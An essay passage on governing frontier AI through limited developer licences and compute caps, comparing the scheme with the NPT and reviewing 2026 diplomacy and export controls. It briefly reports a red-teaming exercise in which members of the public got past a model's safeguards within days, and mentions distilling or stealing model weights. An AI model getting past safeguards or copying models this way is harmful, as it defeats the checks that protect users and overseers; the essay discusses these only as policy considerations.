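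A licensed developer could make its model harder to copy by checking customers' identities and blocking accounts that send suspiciously many queries. Customers could still share the model's answers with others. The copy would usually be weaker than the original, so distillation probably does more to spread existing abilities than to create new ones. That spread still matters if licensing is meant to limit how many developers have dangerous abilities.

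### Punishing a state or its leading firm

Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, a state accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The executive council could then demand more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. Inspectors could visit a suspected secret site within 24 hours of the council's decision.

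But the United States and China would both have to agree to the visit, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would still have its own intelligence and all the information international inspectors had collected, and might reasonably treat a refusal as evidence of cheating.

Any member with credible evidence could also act alone. It would normally try sanctions first, but could eventually sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb the data centre. Other members would promise not to retaliate against a proportionate attack. That promise may hold when the target is a small country, but it is hard to imagine China or the United States accepting an air strike. Barnett thinks leaders worried enough to limit their own AI would probably also enforce the rules on others, though he recognises they might be unwilling to use force.

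Cutting off a country's chip supply is less dangerous, but it works slowly because the country can keep using the chips it has. The United States and its allies already restrict chip sales to China, which is developing its own suppliers, so a further cut would be a weaker threat. Cutting off the United States would require help from Taiwan and the Netherlands, which depend on American protection.

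Suspending a firm's licence would be a more limited penalty, if its own government were willing to impose it. The United States restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, which shows that a government can stop a leading firm from selling a product. But no foreign government had demanded those restrictions, and they ended after two weeks, when Anthropic promised stronger safeguards. Stopping the firm from training for a year while a rival country continued would be much harder.

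Having few licensees makes this problem worse. Suspending one of ten equally large developers removes a tenth of a country's frontier training, while suspending one of two removes half. A small group of firms may also have more influence over the government.

A firm deciding whether to cheat would compare the gain with an expected penalty of

q × s × L

where q is the chance that inspectors catch it, s is the chance that its government then suspends it, and L is the cost of the suspension. Suppose that with twenty licensees q is 50 per cent and s is 80 per cent. The firm then faces a 40 per cent chance of losing L. With four licensees, better inspection might raise q to 90 per cent, but if s fell to 30 per cent, the chance of losing L would be only 27 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that easier inspection doesn't necessarily mean stronger deterrence.

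A treaty could make suspension more likely by making it less disruptive. A suspended firm could lose permission to train but keep selling its existing models, so its customers would not lose access to them. Another option would be to take away a fifth of the firm's compute quota instead of all of it. Suspension would be less of a problem for a single project shared by rival states, because pausing it would stop every member's work at the same time.

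Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, China could also stop an American firm's large training run by having Chinese inspectors withhold approval, without waiting for the United States to suspend the firm. The United States could order the firm to continue anyway, but that would openly break the agreement.

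## Whether excluded countries would accept the limits, and what the NPT shows

Inspections and sanctions can enforce a rule against a few countries that break it, but not against a hundred that reject it. A fixed number of licences would probably create a two-tier order among states. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has maintained such an order since 1970. Nearly every country has joined the treaty, though many think it is unfair.

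### The bargain in the treaty

The NPT sorts countries by a date. A nuclear-weapon state is one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Governments began signing in July 1968, when it was too late for anyone else to qualify. These are the main terms in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text that the UN's disarmament office publishes:

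| Article | Who it applies to | What it requires or allows |
|---|---|---|
| I | The five nuclear-weapon states | They may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them |
| II | All other members | They may not make or acquire nuclear weapons |
| III | All other members | They must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material |
| IV | Everyone | Members keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and must help one another use it |
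| VI | Everyone | Members must negotiate "in good faith" towards nuclear disarmament |
| VIII | Everyone | Amendments need a majority of members, including all five nuclear-weapon states |
| X | Everyone | A member may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests |

The NPT is much more precise about the duties of countries without nuclear weapons than about disarmament. Those countries must never acquire a nuclear weapon, and inspectors check that they comply. The duty to disarm has no deadline, no maximum number of warheads and no inspectors, so a nuclear-weapon state can enlarge its arsenal and still claim to be negotiating in good faith.

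The NPT recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that tested a nuclear device before 1967, so no other country can qualify. India first tested one in 1974, so it could join the treaty only by giving up its weapons. Any of the five could block an amendment changing the date.

Article V of the NPT promised countries without nuclear weapons a share in the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers then hoped to use for digging canals and harbours. An international body with "adequate representation" of those countries was to arrange this, but governments never created it, and they lost interest in the explosions.

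### Fewer nuclear powers than Kennedy feared

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. In 2026 nine have them: the original five plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Those four are about 2 per cent of the 188 UN members outside the original five. South Africa built six bombs, but dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991.

The NPT probably deserves only part of the credit for how few countries have nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend Japan and West Germany with its nuclear weapons, and it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end their nuclear programmes. Many other countries couldn't afford a bomb or saw no use for one. But the treaty made restraint easier, because a country that gave up the bomb could rely on inspectors to check that its neighbours had done the same.

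Early votes on the NPT were a poor guide to which countries would eventually join. In the 1968 UN General Assembly vote, according to the IAEA, four countries opposed the treaty and 21 abstained, including India, Brazil, Argentina and France. All 25 except India later joined. Pakistan and Israel voted in favour but never joined. China and France stayed out until 1992, although the treaty gave them a privileged position.

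Four exceptions, as under the NPT, might be disastrous for AI. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* credits the NPT with keeping the number of nuclear states down, but says that one superintelligence built by an outsider would be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange. A limit on the number of developers could tolerate a few exceptions more easily, provided the extra developers stayed under the compute cap.

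### What the other countries received

India has long objected to the NPT's two classes of member. After India's nuclear tests in 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid" in *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that five countries could not rely on nuclear weapons for their security and expect everyone else to do without them.

The countries without nuclear weapons had their best chance to change the bargain in 1995. The NPT had been in force for 25 years, and a majority of members had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. They chose an indefinite extension. In return, the nuclear powers agreed to stronger reviews, a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996, and work towards a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. Diplomats finished the test-ban treaty on time, but it has never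 entered into force, and the Middle East zone does not exist. If members had chosen 25-year periods instead, the nuclear powers would have had to ask for another extension in 2020.

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) cites a count of 12,241 in January 2025, about 90 per cent of them American or Russian. But the United States and Russia agreed most of the cuts with each other, and their last agreement, New START, expired in February 2026. UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026) reports that strategic arsenals are now under no binding limits for the first time since 1972.

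In 2017, frustrated governments adopted a second treaty, which bans nuclear weapons for everyone. According to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, the treaty had 75 members in December 2026, and another 26 countries had signed but not ratified it. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted its first review conference. This should discourage supporters of one AI limit for everyone, because a rule can treat all countries equally and still fail to attract any of the countries it most needs.

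### Three failed reviews

NPT members hold a review conference about every five years and need unanimous approval to adopt a final document. They last adopted one in 2010 (*NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document*, 2026). In 2015 the United States blocked the document over a proposed conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia blocked it over references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.

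The 2026 NPT review conference ended without agreement on 22 May after four weeks of talks. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the main obstacle was a sentence in the draft ruling out an Iranian nuclear weapon. American diplomats insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and complained that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which were under IAEA safeguards. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

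Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that each of the three conferences broke down over a single regional dispute. If so, the failures may not show that members reject the treaty's division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. But the Middle East zone was part of the nuclear powers' 1995 offer, so the 2015 dispute was also about their failure to deliver it. Negotiators in 2026 had also removed a direct call for the United States and Russia to replace New START. Six months later, UNIDIR's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026) described continuing divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

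Only North Korea has left the NPT. It gave notice in 1993, changed its mind before the notice ran out, and withdrew in 2003, though many members do not recognise its withdrawal. Most countries would gain very little by leaving, because they don't want a bomb. Most of them do want advanced AI, so an AI treaty could not count on its members having so little to gain by leaving.

### Where AI differs from nuclear weapons

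AI's civilian value makes a two-tier order harder to defend. Under the NPT, a country gives up nuclear weapons but may keep the rest of its nuclear industry. Japan, Brazil, Germany and the Netherlands enrich uranium under inspection, although enrichment is a key step towards a bomb. Belfield compares training a model to enriching uranium. By that comparison, a fixed number of training licences would be stricter than the NPT, because excluded countries could not train frontier models at all.

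Because a model is easy to copy, an AI developer can serve a billion foreign customers without giving any of them the weights. This makes it much easier to compensate excluded countries than it is under the NPT, where a nuclear power can share the benefits of its weapons only by handing some over or promising to use them on another country's behalf. But easy copying also means that a country that felt cheated could steal the weights or distil the model, while unhappy NPT members have no similarly easy way to get a bomb.

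The leading AI developers are private firms, which makes their privileges harder to justify than those of the nuclear powers. Kenya might accept that a great power wants weapons for its defence, but it has less reason to accept that Kenyan firms must stay out of a market so that American shareholders can earn more. However, a government can tax a company or make it sell abroad on fixed terms, while nobody can make the United States share its arsenal. Some of the firms say they want international control. In a memo quoted by Gizmodo, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki support an organisation that could coordinate action, including "slowing frontier development when needed". Such a body would restrain the leading firms but wouldn't necessarily let anyone else train frontier AI.

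The best argument for a two-tier order in AI is that even licensed developers would face a limit. The NPT sets no maximum for the five official arsenals, but under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, a licensed American developer could not exceed that amount, and foreign inspectors would check. An order that exempted a consortium such as MAGIC from the cap would lose this advantage.

But under the ceiling, excluded countries might ask why a Brazilian company can't train a model with 10^25 FLOP if OpenAI can do so safely with the same safeguards. Supporters can answer that every additional developer adds risk, whatever its nationality. That is a reason to issue few licences, but it doesn't justify giving them to American companies. A low ceiling also increases the number of countries that might object, since a run of this size needs only 2,500 H100s.

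### An NPT for chips

Under Belfield's "NPT for AI", the Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that met the standards of a new international AI agency. There would be no fixed list of favored countries, and a country that failed to meet the standards could buy chips again after it complied. Belfield thinks the agreement would be easier to enforce than nuclear export controls. Each sensitive nuclear product has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

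He acknowledges that critics might call the agreement unfair and arrogant, as they have called the NPT, and that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent it. He expects countries to comply anyway, because chips become outdated within a few years and developers have to keep buying new ones. This argument works while training runs keep growing, but under a fixed cap, old chips would stay useful until they broke, because the largest permitted run would never need more of them.

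### Expiry dates and conditions for relaxing the limits

An expiry date would let excluded countries bargain again, as NPT members could in 1995. Finke looked at earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none set conditions for ending the treaty entirely. Most only set out how a dissatisfied member can leave.

Finke rates several possible conditions for raising a compute cap. In the table, accuracy is how closely a condition tracks the real danger, verifiability is how clearly everyone can see whether the world has met it, sovereignty is how much freedom governments keep, and precedent is how well similar conditions have worked before.

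| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no set condition for relaxing the cap) | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
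| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A new body sets the conditions later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Finke ranks accuracy as most important, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. Progress in preparedness is the most accurate condition for raising the cap, but it is hard to define. In one project Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a model's safeguards, and none obtained harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that raised the cap after the first test would have raised it too early.

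An absence of incidents is easier to check, but Finke warns that someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose. Licensed firms would have a motive, because a fixed number of licences would protect their monopoly rent.

Finke recommends letting a new organisation work out the conditions during the treaty's first five years. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If members still couldn't agree, they could extend the limits for two years or let them end. The model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, whose members agreed to study damage to the ozone layer before they agreed on any cuts, but Finke's limits would apply from the beginning.

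This plan assumes that the members are China and the NATO countries, so it doesn't explain what influence other countries would have. Finke also suggests that a subset of members could decide when to move to the next phase. If that subset were the countries with licences, the other members would have less influence than the NPT's non-nuclear members had in 1995.

An expiry date would protect excluded countries better if renewing the limit on developers required the votes of a majority of countries without licences. The treaty would also have to rule out an indefinite extension. The per-run cap could continue after the limit on developers expired. If companies expected all limits to end on a known date, they would spend the preceding years preparing for much larger training runs, which is one of Finke's objections to fixed time limits.

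### Routes in, limits on licence holders, and votes

A graduation rule is binding only if the existing licence holders cannot decide who has met its conditions. Belfield writes that members "can reassess" a country that comes into compliance, but this wording does not require them to. An independent agency could instead have a deadline for answering each application, with automatic approval if it missed the deadline. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* sets a 30-day deadline of this kind for training runs, but a graduation rule would also need a limit on extensions.

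Even then, a sixth qualified developer could not enter while five others held all the licences. The treaty could make each licence last five years, with one expiring every year, so newcomers could compete for it. Existing holders would fight this, because they could lose their licences without doing anything wrong. Alternatively, the agency could create a new licence for everyone who qualified, but then it would no longer be limiting the number of developers.

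Limits on licence holders need a penalty that does not depend on the holders' own governments. If a licensed developer exceeded the ceiling, or its government turned inspectors away, excluded countries could gain the right to train up to the ceiling themselves. NPT members have no comparable remedy. A country that is unhappy with progress on disarmament can complain at a review conference or leave the treaty, but neither harms the nuclear powers much. The AI penalty would be risky to use, because one developer's cheating would lead to many more developers being allowed to train. It would work best as a threat against governments that valued their privileged position.

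Votes matter only if they control something the privileged countries want. NPT members can block a final document, but they cannot vote to shrink an arsenal. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would give its members more power, because each would have one vote in the conference that elects most of the council and controls the budget.

If the United States and China rejected that system, they might still accept a rule that raising the ceiling requires both a majority of countries with licences and a majority of countries without. If the two groups disagreed, the ceiling would stay where it was. The agency would still need the power to lower it as algorithms improved.

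### Guaranteed access after June 2026

Forethought's plan and Plan A both promise excluded countries access to advanced models, but a government can quickly take that access away. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government used export controls to restrict foreign access to that model and to the more capable Mythos 5 (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*).

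Business Standard called the order impossible to carry out because Anthropic had many foreign employees working on the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company switched off both models for everyone. The government later lifted the controls on Fable 5, but in mid-July it still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers.

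The United States broke no treaty, because it had never promised anyone access. But the order gives excluded countries a reason to doubt such promises. A government is most likely to cut off the newest models, because they may be the most dangerous, and those are the models excluded countries would most want. Switching to a Chinese supplier might not help. Business Standard reports that China's commerce ministry has met technology companies to discuss restrictions on their best models, including export bans.

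The IAEA has partly solved a similar problem for nuclear fuel. Since 2019 it has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, from which a country can buy if its usual supplier cuts it off for political reasons. An international AI agency could likewise keep copies of licensed models in several regions and run them for excluded countries, so that the developer's government could not switch them off alone. But each extra copy would give thieves another target, and the stored models would go out of date unless developers had to add every new one.

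### Money and seats in a joint project

Revenue is easier to guarantee than access. Article IV of the NPT calls on members that can help develop nuclear energy elsewhere to do so, but sets no amount. An AI agency could collect a fee from each developer before a training run began, so parliaments would not have to approve the money every year. At an illustrative fee of $10 million per 10^24 FLOP, a developer would pay $100 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP. The Montreal Protocol's fund is a precedent for financial support. However, money alone would not give a country the skilled workers or bargaining power that come with having its own AI developer.

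Membership in a pooled project could provide some of both, if engineers from the member countries worked there and their governments controlled something the host needed. Forethought's plan to divide the encrypted model weights among the founders is one way to give them such control. Without that control, a host government could exclude its foreign partners as easily as the United States cut off Anthropic's foreign customers.

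### What governments now say

In September 2026 the office of the President of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland and Norway had organised. According to Hindustan Times (2026), 22 leaders supported it at first, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed. By 30 October the number of supporting leaders had passed 30, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

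The leaders want developers to test models before release and let independent evaluators examine them. They ask UN members to consider a new institution that could set standards, help with verification and bring governments together when AI reaches agreed capability levels. They also want countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise, so the gap between countries does not widen. None of the proposals that Hindustan Times describes would cap compute or limit the number of developers.

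Countries without frontier developers may have more influence over AI than non-nuclear states had over nuclear weapons, because they are also customers. According to PYMNTS, Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil, South Africa and EU members admit AI products to their markets only after safety tests and independent audits. The same countries could demand guaranteed access or a graduation rule in return for accepting a limit on developers. They would have to act together, since a company could more easily do without one market than all of them.

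China's official position resembles Article IV of the NPT. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, the Chinese government declared that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. A common ceiling or a standards-based licence could fit this principle, but a fixed number of licences would be hard to reconcile with it, even though Chinese companies would probably receive some.

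Developing countries have mostly asked for help to build their own AI industries. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on this subject, which more than 140 countries sponsored. In 2025 the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India and South Africa, called for AI rules that address the needs of all countries, including those of the global south. Kenya and South Africa have since supported the September call, so such countries may also want strict safety rules. This support does not show whether they would give up training near a ceiling, and no government has formally asked them.

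The United States and China are discussing much less than a compute cap. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. MacCarthy and Schonander think the dialogue should be a technical exchange about testing, hacking and weapons, not a negotiation over limits, and they would keep export controls and open models off the agenda. An earlier meeting in Geneva in 2024 went badly, partly because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials.

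After another summit in September, Axios reported that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and what the US government calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. Neither Brazil nor Kenya is part of these talks. The NPT also began with two governments, the United States and the Soviet Union, which presented identical drafts in 1967. The drafts had no article on disarmament and no end date. Before the treaty opened for signature, while the superpowers still needed other countries to join, those countries obtained Article VI, which covers disarmament, and a vote after 25 years on how long to extend the treaty.
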